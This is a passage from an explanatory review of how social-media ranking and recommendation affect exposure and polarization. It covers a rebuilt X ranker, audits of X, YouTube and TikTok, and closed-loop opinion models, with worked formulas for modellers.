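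The effect of changing a ranking weight on exposure depends on all the competing posts. The scores of two posts determine which ranks higher, but not how many people see each. To estimate exposure well, a simulation therefore needs a realistic set of candidate posts, with realistic differences between their predicted reactions.

Li and Gao instead make a post's total exposure proportional to its score divided by the median score, so B would get 2.02 times A's exposure under the old weights and 1.18 times under the new. This is convenient when a model tracks posts rather than individual feeds, but it spreads exposure more evenly than X does. In their simulation, the top tenth of posts got 82.5% of all exposure, while on the real platform the top tenth of the same posts got 98.1% of the impressions, X's count of views. Huge followings and reposts, rather than ranking, may explain part of the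 difference.

### Rebuilding the ranker

Li and Gao studied how the scoring affects posts that link to unreliable news sites, using 40.3 million tweets about the 2024 US election posted while the 2023 algorithm was running. They labelled a post low-credibility if every linked site they could classify was on a list of fake-news and conspiracy sources, and high-credibility if every one was a mainstream outlet. Only 2.2% of the tweets got either label.

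They then trained a neural network of the Heavy Ranker's design on these tweets. Its 18 inputs describe the author, the post and the time of day, but not the reader, so each post has the same score for everyone. The simulation is therefore suitable for studying which posts do well overall, but it cannot show whether ranking sends different people different views.

Calibration fixed three parameters: the share of posts that get any reaction (21.6%), the exposure of a post with the median score (100.9), and how unevenly reactions are distributed. Li and Gao chose them so that the simulated reply counts matched the real ones in the share of posts with no replies, the average for the rest, and the variance once the largest 5% were removed. The average simulated reply count was 8.9, close to the real 8.2, which is unsurprising because the calibration used reply counts. Impressions provide a better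 test because the calibration did not use them. Low-credibility posts got 22.1% of the simulated exposure of labelled posts and 20.6% of the real impressions.

The "exposures" are best read as relative amounts. The average tweet in the data drew 39 likes from 2,108 impressions, or about 1.9% per view, but the rebuilt ranker puts the chance of a like near 50%. That figure makes more sense as the chance that a post will get likes from anyone than as the chance that a particular viewer will like it.

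On the real platform, the average low-credibility post also got only a third as many impressions as the average high-credibility one. Li and Gao's claim is narrower than their paper's title suggests. They argue that adding up the reactions gives low-credibility posts more exposure than a stricter rule would, not that they get more than mainstream news. They define the gap as low-credibility exposure minus high-credibility exposure, which is negative from the start, so when they write that a rule "narrows" the gap, they mean that low-credibility posts fall even further behind.

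Changing the weights did little to move the gap in the wanted direction. Li and Gao tried 2,083 sets of weights, and 74.3% of them moved it the opposite way. The August 2026 weights did not change the gap by a statistically significant amount and barely changed the order of posts. Counting only replies and quotes, not likes or reposts, had 6.9% of the effect of their best alternative rule.

Li and Gao's explanation is that a weighted sum always lets one reaction substitute for another. Under the 2023 weights, a 27-point increase in the predicted percentage chance of a like offset a one-point decrease in that of a reply. New weights change this ratio, but enough predicted likes can still offset missing replies. Their data also suggest that removing likes and reposts could not change much because replies already supplied about four fifths of the score. When they compared posts with equal total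 engagement, the average predicted chance of a reply was 0.238 for low-credibility posts and 0.282 for high-credibility posts. Multiplied by the reply weight of 13.5, the lower figure contributes 3.2 to an average score of 3.9.

The alternative that worked best is a threshold. Let S be the ordinary score and S_slow the part of it that comes from replies and quotes. The new score is:

S × σ((S_slow − θ) / s)

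Here σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when S_slow equals the threshold θ, and s sets how sharply it rises. In the two-post example with the 2023 weights, S_slow is 0.135 for A and 0.54 for B. With θ at 0.3 and s at 0.1 (values chosen for the example), A keeps 16% of its score and B keeps 92%. This reduces their scores to 0.046 and 0.527, so B's score is now more than eleven times A's, up from twice. Doubling A's predicted likes would still add very little to its score.

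In the simulation, a threshold of 2 cut the low-credibility share of exposure by 8.1% and raised the high-credibility share by 6.4%. Together these figures imply a modest drop in the low-credibility share, from about 44% of exposure in the test sample to about 40%. The starting share is higher than in the real data because the test used equal numbers of low- and high-credibility posts. According to the ranker's own predictions, engagement did not fall, since the threshold mostly reordered the middle of the ranking and left the top tenth unchanged.

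The threshold does not detect misinformation, however. Li and Gao had a language model rate the claims in 400 tweets, and the threshold demoted the misleading tweets slightly less than the others. It was no better at demoting tweets to which X's users had attached fact-checking notes.

Replies may also not be the thoughtful responses that Li and Gao take them to be. People sometimes reply to insult each other, and authors can write posts to attract replies. X seems to have noticed this. Mick reports that it now labels posts that push people to reply and that, according to the code's description, predicted replies do not count in favour of a post with this label. The public code is missing one switch, so it is not certain that X applies this rule.

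Two simplifications limit what the simulation can predict about a lasting change. First, total exposure is set at the start, so a repost does not put the post in front of anybody new, and the multiplying effect of R is absent. Second, the ranker does not relearn. On a real platform, a new scoring rule would change what people see and react to, and training on those reactions would change the predicted chances themselves. Li and Gao acknowledge that their figures describe the immediate effect and not where the system would settle. Anybody using these figures in a model that runs for months would have to add the relearning.

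### What audits of the real platform find

An audit compares an existing platform's algorithmic feed with a baseline feed. It can measure amplification without knowledge of the algorithm's weights, but it cannot show which part of the pipeline is responsible.

Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent audit by synthetic accounts, reported in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*. They ran 1,120 accounts on X from 5 to 28 November 2024, just after the US presidential election. A language model operated each account according to one of 14 personas, which combined census demographics with a political type from the Pew Research Center. The model read posts and decided whether to like them, follow the author, open the replies or move on. Every account browsed both the algorithmic "For You" feed and the chronological "Following" feed,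 which was the baseline. Over more than 200,000 exposures, the "For You" feed amplified toxic, polarizing, political and right-leaning posts, but did not significantly amplify left-leaning ones.

If an audit gives amplification as a relative rise, a modeller who needs shares can convert it:

new share = old share × (1 + relative rise)

Suppose, with invented figures, that political posts make up 40% of the chronological feed and that the algorithm raises this share by 15% in relative terms. They then make up 40% × 1.15 = 46% of the algorithmic feed, which is about two more political posts in a feed of 35. A larger relative rise can be smaller in absolute terms. If 5% of posts in a chronological feed were toxic, a 40% relative rise would bring them only to 7%.

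There is a trap in putting such a figure into a simulation. Suppose the simulated feed draws posts at random, and political posts have a higher weight in the draw. A weight of 1.15 would be too low, because extra political posts also raise the total that the shares have to add up to. The right weight is the ratio of the odds:

(0.46 / 0.54) ÷ (0.40 / 0.60) ≈ 1.28

With each political post 1.28 times as likely to be drawn as any other post, their share comes out at 46%.

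Morosini and colleagues also varied the age, gender or location that an account displayed while keeping its persona the same. On average this made almost no difference, but it had effects in different directions for particular personas. A simulation with one amplification factor for everyone will therefore miss some of the algorithm's effects. For example, the algorithm amplified right-leaning posts for users of both camps, but showed right-leaning users fewer left-leaning posts than their chronological feeds did.

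Synthetic accounts are cheap and easy to control, but they lack real users' social ties and long history on the platform. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli and colleagues (2025) studied 806 US residents instead. In February 2023 they collected each person's algorithmic and chronological feeds at the same moment. The algorithmic feeds contained more emotional posts and more hostility toward the other political side, and these were not necessarily the posts people said they preferred.

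If simulated users react only to posts they like, a feed ranked by predicted reactions will automatically favour the posts they want to see, and the model cannot reproduce what Milli and colleagues found. Each user therefore needs one number for the chance of reacting to a post and another for how much they want to see it, and the ranker should have access only to the first.

Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, used the same feeds to examine which accounts gained or lost exposure under the algorithm. About three quarters of the participants leaned left, so they matched each of the 188 right-leaning participants with a similar left-leaning one. Elon Musk, who had bought the company a few months earlier, appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of these 376 people and in the algorithmic feeds of 179. The Associated Press appeared in the chronological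 feeds of 52 people and the algorithmic feeds of 12, and the *New York Times* in those of 56 and 23. An index of how concentrated exposure was on a few accounts was 0.24 for the chronological feeds and 0.46 for the algorithmic ones. The direction of this difference agrees with the chronological runs of Larooij and Törnberg's simulation.

Right-leaning accounts gained reach in the algorithmic feeds of Democrats, Republicans and independents. Efstratiou and colleagues ran a regression on 2,667 accounts to find out why. Accounts gained reach if they posted agitating material or if Musk had replied to or reposted them. Once the regression included these and other characteristics, leaning right made no difference compared with being neutral. The team concludes that right-leaning accounts did well because of how they behaved and whom they were close to, rather than because of their politics.

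This is only half convincing, because in the same regression left-leaning accounts still lost reach compared with neutral ones, so a difference between left and right remained. Musk's attention is also a doubtful cause, since he may have replied to certain accounts because the algorithm was already showing them to him. For modellers, the study shows that a simulated ranker with no political preference can favour one side simply because that side is more or less provocative than the other.

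The study also contains evidence that echo chambers come from people rather than the algorithm. Participants on the same political side had more accounts in common in the chronological feed (partisan sorting index 0.15) than in the algorithmic one (0.06). The algorithm made the feed angrier and more centralised, but also more politically mixed. A model that assumes more algorithmic ranking means more segregation would get the direction of that last effect wrong.

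The two audits' results on political content seem to conflict. Morosini and colleagues found more of it in the algorithmic feed, whereas Efstratiou and colleagues found that accounts lost reach if they posted a lot of it. But the second result compares equally agitating accounts, and political accounts tend to be more agitating. The audits also took place 21 months apart and measured different things, with one counting posts and the other counting the people an account reached. Using an amplification factor from either audit for another year would be rash.

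Comparable audits of other platforms are harder to find in a form modellers can use. Li and Gao mention a 2023 study in which Guess and colleagues switched real Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed during the 2020 US election. Efstratiou and colleagues describe a 2024 YouTube study in which Hosseinmardi and colleagues used pairs of bots. One bot behaved like a real user and the other followed recommendations at random, so that the difference would separate the user's taste from the algorithm's contribution. These designs use different baselines, so their amplification figures are not directly comparable, and X's figures are a poor substitute for missing ones from TikTok.

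### A chronological feed is not neutral

Most of these figures are relative to a chronological feed. Showing the newest posts first is also a ranking rule, and it favours people who post a lot.

Suppose a user follows 20 accounts, one of which posts 20 times a day and the others once each. In a chronological feed, the busy account supplies 20 of the day's 39 posts, or 51%. If a ranking algorithm instead gives every account 5% of the user's attention, the usual comparison with the chronological baseline shows the busy account's exposure cut to a tenth and each of the others' amplified almost twofold (0.05 ÷ 1/39 = 1.95). An auditor might report that the algorithm is biased against the busy account, although it treats all the accounts equally. X's discount for repeated authors works in this direction, so some of the amplification that auditors measure on X may come from removing the advantage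 that the baseline gives frequent posters.

Efstratiou and colleagues point out that somebody who follows few accounts will see each of them more often in a chronological feed. This is one reason they counted the people an account reached instead of its total exposures. A few such users could have dominated results based on exposures.

A harder problem is that the follow list is partly a product of earlier algorithms, because people follow accounts that the platform has shown them. If X recommended a provocative commentator in 2022 and the user followed, the commentator's posts now appear in the chronological feed and count as the user's own choice. Switching a real user to a chronological feed therefore removes only the current ranking, and the comparison misses the effect of earlier recommendations. The synthetic accounts have the same problem on a smaller scale, since they could follow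 authors they had just come across in the algorithmic feed.

Comparing the "For You" feed with the "Following" feed measures ranking and recommendation together, because only the "For You" feed contains posts from accounts the user does not follow. An auditor who wants the effect of ranking alone can restrict both feeds to followed accounts and compare the shares again. This is easier in a simulation, where the modeller can order the same list of candidate posts by predicted engagement, by time, at random and with equal attention for each account, then report the amplification under engagement ranking relative to each of the other three. If a type of post gains in all three comparisons, the ranking favours it. If it gains only against the chronological feed, this is probably because its authors post infrequently.

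## Modelling recommended posts and accounts

A platform can recommend a single post or an account to follow. A recommended post causes one exposure, but following a recommended account changes the follow network and so affects all later exposures.

Recommending an account can produce many more exposures than recommending a single post. Suppose an account posts twice a day and each follower sees half of its posts. A new follower who stays for 100 days gets 100 exposures. If users accept one in ten suggestions to follow the account, each suggestion produces ten exposures on average, as many as ten recommended posts.

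### Two procedures

Recommended posts need a step that runs every time somebody posts:

```
for each new post by author A:
    readers = followers of A
    for each user U who does not follow A:
        score[U] = similarity(A, U)
    draw k of these users, with chances proportional to score
    for each drawn user U:
        with probability s, add U to readers
    for each user U in readers:
        apply the update rule to U
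```

Suggested accounts need a step that runs from time to time and changes the network:

```
every T steps:
    for each user U:
        for each account A that U does not follow:
            score[A] = similarity(A, U)
        suggest the m accounts with the highest scores
        for each suggested account A:
            with probability a, make U a follower of A
```

The modeller has to choose the similarity score, the number of recommendations (k or m) and the chance that a recommendation succeeds (s or a).

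A common score is the Jaccard index, the number of friends two users share divided by the number of different friends they have between them. If two users have five friends each and share three, the index is 3/7, or 0.43. The index ignores opinions, but it still picks mostly like-minded people wherever friends tend to agree. Other scores use opinions directly. In one version of personalised PageRank, a random walker starts from a user and moves from friend to friend, more often to those with similar opinions, and regularly jumps back to the start. The people it visits most often get the highest scores.

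To be compared fairly, the two mechanisms should add about the same number of exposures. In a network of n users with two-way friendships, a new link gives two people one extra reader each. Giving everyone k extra readers therefore takes n × k/2 links, or n × k/(2a) suggestions if users accept a share a of them. With 100 users and four extra readers per post, that is 200 links, which take 200 suggestions if users accept all of them and 2,000 if they accept one in ten.

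The acceptance rate is the hardest of these choices, because outsiders cannot see which suggestions users turned down. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms* uses this formula, with coefficients chosen to match how links form on Mastodon:

chance of following = σ(−1 + 2 × similarity of interests + past engagement)

As before, σ is the logistic function. Past engagement runs from 0 to 1. With no past engagement, a user follows a stranger with identical interests 73% of the time and one with nothing in common 27%. Both figures look high for a suggestion that many people would scroll past, so much lower values are also worth trying.

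### Language-model agents with and without recommendation

An October 2026 study, *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks*, compares the two mechanisms. Each simulation runs for 200 steps and has 100 LLM agents with an average of five friends each. At each step, one agent writes a post about remote work. Every reader then picks a new opinion from eleven descriptions, ranging from "as strongly against as you can be" to the same strength in favour. The prompt includes the reader's current opinion and stubbornness.

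One mechanism sent each post to four extra readers. For the other, the experimenters added 200 links before the simulation started, as if users had accepted every suggestion. They tested each mechanism with the Jaccard index and with the opinion-sensitive PageRank score, and also ran a baseline without recommendation. They ran each of these five conditions ten times, using the same ten networks and sets of starting opinions for every condition.

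Without recommendation, the variance of opinion ended at 0.64 on average, where 1 would mean that half of the agents stood at each end of the scale. Recommendation raised the variance by a statistically significant amount in all four cases. The smallest increase was 0.05 (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.095), for suggested accounts with the Jaccard index, and the largest was 0.12 (0.044 to 0.206), for recommended posts with the opinion-sensitive score. These intervals overlap widely, so the study gives no good reason to think one mechanism is more polarising than the other.

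Recommendation also gave the agents about 80% more to read. An average post had five readers in the baseline and about nine in the other conditions. The experimenters therefore repeated the comparison, stopping each recommendation run once it had produced as many exposures as the baseline did in 200 steps. These runs took 113 steps on average, close to the expected 200 × 5/9 ≈ 111.

| Condition | Distance from neutral, 200 steps | Distance from neutral, equal exposures | Variance, equal exposures |
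|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Suggested accounts, Jaccard | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Suggested accounts, opinion-sensitive | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Recommended posts, Jaccard | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Recommended posts, opinion-sensitive | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.72 |

With equal exposures, the rise in the average distance from neutral was about half as large, and the rise in variance shrank from 0.05–0.12 to 0.04–0.08. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these smaller rises. The variance typically differed by about 0.15 from run to run, so chance may account for part of them.

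Extra contact can polarise these agents even when it isn't selected for similarity, because of how they react to posts. In tests with three language models, a message from the opposite side pushed agents further toward their own side in 27% to 40% of cases, and a more moderate message from their own side made them more extreme in 18% to 23%. The prompt lists both reactions as possible, so they are partly built into the update rule. Under DeGroot averaging, extra contact would normally bring the group to a consensus sooner. Even with the language models, very large numbers of recommendations sometimes led to less polarisation than moderate numbers did.

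A simulation therefore has to separate the effect of more contact from the effect of more selective contact. Stopping early does this imperfectly, because the shortened runs contain 113 posts with many readers each, rather than 200 posts with fewer. A cleaner method is to add a condition in which every post gets four extra readers chosen at random. Comparing this condition with the baseline gives the effect of more contact, and comparing it with the condition that adds similar readers gives the effect of selection.

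Any difference between the two mechanisms could likewise come from how they were implemented. For suggested accounts, the program linked the 200 highest-scoring pairs. For recommended posts, it chose readers at random, weighted by score, which is less selective. The prompt also told readers whether they had a connection to the author.

### Networks that change during the run

The links in those experiments changed only once, before anybody posted. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms*, 100 users post, read and follow each other for 50 steps, and the neural network that makes recommendations is regularly retrained on their behaviour. Starting recommendations at step 40 instead of step 10 made content 9% more diverse and lowered transitivity, the tendency of two friends of the same person to be friends with each other, from 0.27 to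 0.24.

The paper attributes 58% of the difference in transitivity to links between groups that users form on their own before recommendations begin and that survive afterwards. Every run ended at step 50, so an early start also meant 40 steps of recommendation instead of 10. The paper attributes only 15% of the difference to these extra steps, but it would be better to give both versions the same number of steps after recommendations begin. The effect also shrinks as the number of users grows, from 10% with 100 users to 6% with 5,000 and 5% with 10,000, where it is no longer statistically significant.

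This simulation does include a random recommender, which raised clustering less than the personalised ones did. When the researchers removed users' preference for following similar people, clustering fell almost to its level without recommendations. So in this model, the recommender raises clustering largely by giving people more chances to follow similar people, which they already prefer to do.

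A recommender can also reduce clustering. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) simulates 600 users, who influence each other under the Friedkin–Johnsen rule, and 50 creators, who adapt to their audiences. The recommender offers each user the five creators closest to a target opinion. When the target was the user's own opinion, users formed distinct clusters around creators.

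Schüepp and colleagues then set the target to the average opinion of everyone within d steps of the user in the network. If a user's opinion is 0.8 and the average around them is 0.4, the recommender now looks for creators near 0.4. At d = 3, clustering fell sharply while satisfaction stayed high. At d = 6, little clustering remained, but satisfaction was much lower.

"Satisfaction" here is only the closeness of the content to the user's opinion, so the model has no users who get bored with agreement or resent being nudged. The best value of d may also depend on the size of the network. Each user has about 11 direct influences, so three steps can take in much of a network of 600 people. Three steps would cover a far smaller share of a platform with millions of users.

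### What YouTube recommends and what people choose

To set the strength of recommendation in a model, a researcher needs to know what real users would have watched without it. The YouTube experiment mentioned earlier, reported by Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, approaches this question by removing the user's choices instead of the recommendations. They took the viewing histories of 125 people from a large US panel, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each history, four bots watched the same first 60 videos. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations by fixed rules. One always took the top video in the sidebar, one took a random video from the sidebar, and one took a random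 video from the homepage.

On average, the bots that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the real person. The gap was small for people who watched centrist news and larger for people with more partisan viewing histories. The homepage had the strongest moderating effect of the three sources. Following recommendations for longer did not lead to more extreme videos.

The team also had bots switch from a far-right viewer's history to a centrist's. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after the bots had watched 30 to 40 of the centrist's videos, however long the earlier history. On the homepage a few remained after 90, and they faded more slowly when the far-right history was longer. A modeller can represent this with a memory parameter that multiplies the weight of an old interest each time the user watches a new video. For the weight to fall to 5% of its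 original value after 30 videos, the parameter has to be 0.05^(1/30), or about 0.9. It should be closer to 1 for the homepage.

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) let people choose which videos to watch and varied the recommendations they saw. They built an imitation of YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In the three main experiments, participants watched a first video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more. Each time, they chose from four videos, either two from each side of the issue or three from the side of the last video and one from the other.

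Somebody who chose at random from the slanted menus would pick a video from the starting side 75% of the time in the first round, but only 62.5%, 56.3% and 53.1% of the time in the next three, because one choice from the other side tilts the next menu that way. The average is about 62%, compared with 50% for the balanced menu, so the slant alone should shift choices by about 12 percentage points. The actual shift toward their own side was 6 points for liberals and 12 for conservatives.

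Attitudes changed much less than viewing did. Liu and colleagues could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on a policy scale from 0 to 1, and nearly all the effects of the slanted menu were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions, of 0.03 and 0.05, came from one experiment on the minimum wage.

Participants' choices matter as much as their attitudes for modelling exposure. They chose videos from their own side only 4 to 5 points more often than chance, a smaller effect than that of the slanted menu. So in this experiment the supply of videos influenced viewing at least as much as taste did. The set-up favoured supply because participants could not search for something else or go to another site. Even so, a simulation in which users' tastes determine everything they watch would not fit these results.

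### Short-video feeds

Almost all posts in a TikTok feed are recommended, so comparing them with posts from followed accounts is of little use. Auditors instead compare accounts with different histories.

In *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026), TikTok accounts searched for a topic and watched 25 videos about it, then watched every video on that topic in the feed and skipped the rest. Cooking and sports betting each made up 44.5% of the next 200 videos, compared with 8.5% and 1.5% respectively for an account that skipped everything. TikTok amplified cooking about five times and sports betting about thirty times, so a modeller would do better to set the share of the feed that an established interest gets than to apply one amplification factor to every topic.

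The team then copied accounts by replaying their viewing records to TikTok's servers, so that accounts with identical histories could behave differently. Over the next 200 videos, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed if the account kept watching it, 16% if it skipped cooking videos and 4.75% if it marked them "Not Interested". A simulated feed that draws posts at random can reproduce this by multiplying the weight of cooking videos by the ratio of odds, as before, which is 0.43 for skipping and 0.11 for "Not Interested".

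When accounts that had been skipping a topic started watching it again, the topic often returned to their feeds. This happened in all five runs for cooking, four of five for fitness and two of five for sports betting. Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse, but they compare these accounts with others that kept rejecting the topic. Showing that the old interest still affects TikTok's recommendations would also require a comparison with an account that starts watching the topic for the first time. If the topic grew just as fast for that account, the system would only be learning the interest afresh.

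Some interests come to fill much more of a feed than others. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) used language models to operate 68 accounts. In one part of the audit, each account began with an interest in one contested topic but also watched any cooking video it came across. Over 15 days, the eight accounts for US politics received 5,117 videos on their topic. The eight for flat-earth theories received 735, those for vaccines 126 and those for climate change 6. Politics settled at 60% to 80% of the feed, while cooking gradually displaced the other topics. Hashtags about vaccines are roughly as popular as those about US politics, so popularity alone probably does not explain the difference.

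Vombatkere, Mousavi and Zannettou (2024), in *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, sort recommended videos into those that exploit a user's known interests and those that explore new ones. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) cites their work for the figure that 30% to 50% of recommended videos typically exploit known interests. The share was higher in the audit by Pecher and colleagues, rising to about 70% and sometimes 80%. The audit's accounts liked and bookmarked every relevant video, which few people do, so 30% to 50% is probably more accurate for ordinary users.

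Audits of political bias disagree more seriously. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran 323 accounts over 27 weeks. Accounts that had watched Republican videos received about 11.5% more content from their own side than accounts that had watched Democratic videos received from theirs. The Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the other side than the Republican accounts did, and most of it attacked Democrats. Likes, views and other visible engagement did not explain the imbalance, but the team could not determine whether the algorithm, the supply of videos or something else caused it.

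In January 2026, Pecher and colleagues found a tilt in the opposite direction. Four accounts that had watched videos from both sides equally received mostly left-leaning political videos, whose share rose from about 85% to 90%. The team suggests that US events at the time may have contributed. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) tracked the reach of 2,753 videos from 67 political accounts and found no evidence that TikTok suppressed one side to a moderate or large degree. This result is compatible with either tilt, because videos from both sides can get equal views while reaching different audiences.

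Even the basic behaviour of TikTok's feed is hard to establish. In the pilot for the audit of comment sections, passively watching partisan videos was not enough to personalise an account's politics, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues did personalise accounts by having them watch up to 400 videos. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that earlier audits reproduce poorly and that their findings soon go out of date. A model of TikTok should therefore not have a fixed partisan bias. It would be safer to run it separately with a bias in each direction and with no bias.

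### Whether demand drives extreme viewing

The YouTube studies support a strong argument that people watch extreme content because they want it. Few people watch much of it, and only about 1% of the histories that Hosseinmardi and colleagues sampled showed heavy far-right viewing. Those who watch it tend to seek it out. In earlier research that Liu and colleagues review, viewers often reached political videos through links on other sites, and people who watched extreme channels tended to subscribe to them already.

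A recommender that learns from millions of viewers will usually offer someone with rare tastes something more ordinary than they would have picked, which is consistent with the bot results. The sidebar also changes soon after a viewer's habits do, and political attitudes barely change when researchers deliberately slant the recommendations. If this is right, a simulation in which a recommender turns moderates into extremists has the wrong main cause, and turning off recommendations would not reduce how much extreme content committed viewers watch.

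This is more convincing than the popular story of mass radicalisation, at least for the average YouTube viewer since 2019, when the company changed its algorithm to reduce borderline content. But the bots follow recommendations without making choices of their own, so they don't show what people would choose without recommendations, and the effects of choice and recommendation do not simply add up. Suppose a sidebar offers nine neutral videos and one with a partisan score of 0.5. A bot that picks at random gets an average score of 0.05, while a person who always takes the partisan video gets 0.5. The method attributes the difference of 0.45 to the person's preference, but without the sidebar that person might never have found the video. The real histories, like follow lists, are also partly a product of earlier recommendations.

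An average can also hide a small group of susceptible people. If a slanted feed moved one viewer in a thousand by half the policy scale, the average would shift by 0.0005 of its length, a fortieth of the smallest effect that Liu and colleagues could reliably detect. Their participants watched for 23 minutes on average, so the experiments do not rule out a slow change over months or years. Hosseinmardi and colleagues used histories from desktop computers only, and their bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days.

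Both designs also study viewers one at a time. A bot has no friends to send a video to, and a participant in an imitation of YouTube cannot make a channel more popular on the real one. So neither experiment would detect it if recommendations changed what other people see, by leading a few viewers to share more extreme videos or by giving channels a reason to produce them.

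## Modelling feedback among users, the algorithm and people who post

Audits of X, YouTube and TikTok measure amplification over a few days or weeks. The simplest way to use such a figure in a simulation is as a fixed multiplier. If an audit finds 1.15 times as many political posts in the algorithmic feed as in the baseline, the simulated feed has the same excess in every round. A fixed multiplier is reasonable for a platform that doesn't respond to its users, but most large platforms learn from clicks, likes and replies. Their amplification therefore changes over the simulated period, and differently for each user.

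*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes users, the recommender and the people who post as three systems that feed into one another, and explains how this can make small errors grow. If a recommender predicts a group's tastes poorly, members of that group engage less, which leaves even less data for learning what they want. Users also can't react to posts they never see, so the recommender gets little evidence when it wrongly leaves a post out.

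### One user and two kinds of article

Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, reduced the loop to one user and a news site that recommends one article at a time. The user's opinion o runs from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour), and every article has a position p of either −1 or 1. Opinion affects clicks:

chance of a click = ½ + ½ × o(t) × p(t)

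Recommendations affect opinion:

o(t+1) = α × o(0) + β × o(t) + γ × p(t)

The weights α, β and γ add up to 1. This is the Friedkin–Johnsen rule with an article in place of other people. Finally, clicks affect recommendations. The site first shows one article from each side, in random order. From then on, it compares the share of "for" articles that the user has clicked with the share of "against" articles. It shows an article from the side with the higher share with probability 1 − ε and from the other side with probability ε. If the shares are equal, it chooses each side with equal probability.

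In one of Rossi and colleagues' examples, α and γ are 0.15, β is 0.70, ε is 0.05 and the user's opinion starts at 0.30, mildly in favour. The table shows one possible sequence of events.

| Round | Article | Chance of a click | Clicked? | Opinion afterwards | Clicks so far: for, against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | For | 65% | Yes | 0.405 | 1 of 1, none shown |
| 2 | Against | 30% | No | 0.179 | 1 of 1, 0 of 1 |
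| 3 | For | 59% | Yes | 0.320 | 2 of 2, 0 of 1 |
| 4 | For | 66% | No | 0.419 | 2 of 3, 0 of 1 |
| 5 | For | 71% | Yes | 0.488 | 3 of 4, 0 of 1 |
| 6 | For | 74% | Yes | 0.537 | 4 of 5, 0 of 1 |

After round 2 the user gets "for" articles 95% of the time, all because of one click and one ignored headline. As long as that side stays ahead, the user's average opinion approaches:

[α × o(0) + γ × (1 − 2ε)] / (α + γ) = (0.045 + 0.135) / 0.30 = 0.60

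The user then clicks on 77% of articles. If articles were chosen at random, the average opinion would be 0.15 and the click rate 50%. The recommender only counts clicks, yet it has shifted the average opinion by 0.45.

The same user could also end up on the other side. The first two articles have a 13% chance of leaving "against" ahead, and a tie followed by a coin toss can also put it ahead. If "against" stays ahead, the opinion settles around −0.30 and the click rate is 63.5%. With these weights, both outcomes are possible for any user who starts between −0.9 and 0.9.

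A fixed multiplier can't reproduce this. Suppose half of a large group start at 0.30 and half at −0.30. By symmetry, each side gets about half of all exposures, so an audit that pools the users will find an amplification of 1 for both sides. A simulation with that multiplier would bring the users to 0.15 and −0.15. With the learning recommender, each user ends up near ±0.6 or ±0.3.

The site can reduce the shift by recommending more articles at random, but it then gets fewer clicks. For a user who starts at 0, raising ε from 0.05 to 0.25 reduces the shift from 0.45 to 0.25 and the click rate from 70% to 56%. This removes less than half of the shift but more than two thirds of the site's gain in click rate over recommending only random articles.

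Rossi and colleagues assume that a headline changes the user's opinion even without a click. They chose this so that confirmation bias could affect opinion only through the recommender, which would then be the source of any distortion. Their assumption that every article is extreme is more questionable. If the articles' positions were −0.3 and 0.3, a user who started at 0.30 and mostly saw "for" articles would become slightly more moderate, settling at 0.285. Their recommender also keeps using every past click, whereas YouTube's sidebar dropped an old interest after 30 to 40 videos.

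### Which starting opinions are prone to polarize

*Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, by Ella Davidson and Mengbin Ye, extends the loop to 500 users and to videos with 21 stances, evenly spaced from −1 to 1. In each of 1,000 rounds, every user gets one video, watches a fraction w of it, and may like it, dislike it or do neither. If x is the user's opinion and s the video's stance, then:

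w = 1 / (1 + e^(−5xs))

x(t+1) = 0.9 × [w × s + (1 − w) × x(t)] + 0.1 × x(0)

The recommender scores each stance by how often the user has liked it, how much of it the user has watched, and how many recent likes it has had from all users. It then picks a stance at random, with higher-scoring stances more likely to be picked. One parameter sets how strongly the recommender favours the top-scoring stances.

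When most users started near neutral, their opinions always spread out. With a recommender that strongly favoured the top scores, the average squared opinion, which measures how extreme people are, rose by 69%. This measure fell when users started in two opposing camps.

The two populations ended up more alike than the percentages suggest. The average squared opinion began at about 0.14 in the neutral population and 0.27 in the divided one, so a 69% rise brought the neutral population only to about 0.24. The loop seems to pull both populations toward a similar spread, as one might expect when starting opinions have a weight of only 0.1. When the weight was 0.8, the recommender had a much smaller effect in the same direction.

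The watch-time formula also builds in some of the pull toward extremes. A user with an opinion of 0.2 watches 55% of a video with a stance of 0.2, but 73% of a video with a stance of 1. The recommender therefore learns from watch time that users with mild opinions prefer extreme videos. Likes counteract this, because users mostly like videos close to their own opinion.

In some runs one stance went viral. In one of these, videos with a stance of 0.1 took over everybody's feed after about 800 rounds, and opinions gathered between 0 and 0.2. In *Modelling the Closed Loop Between a Personalised Recommender System*, a short summary of the same work, Davidson and Ye explain that viral content reduced polarization because it was always close to neutral. They expect an extreme viral video would radicalize people instead. They have not yet compared the model with real data, so the model offers little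 support for promoting viral content to reduce polarization.

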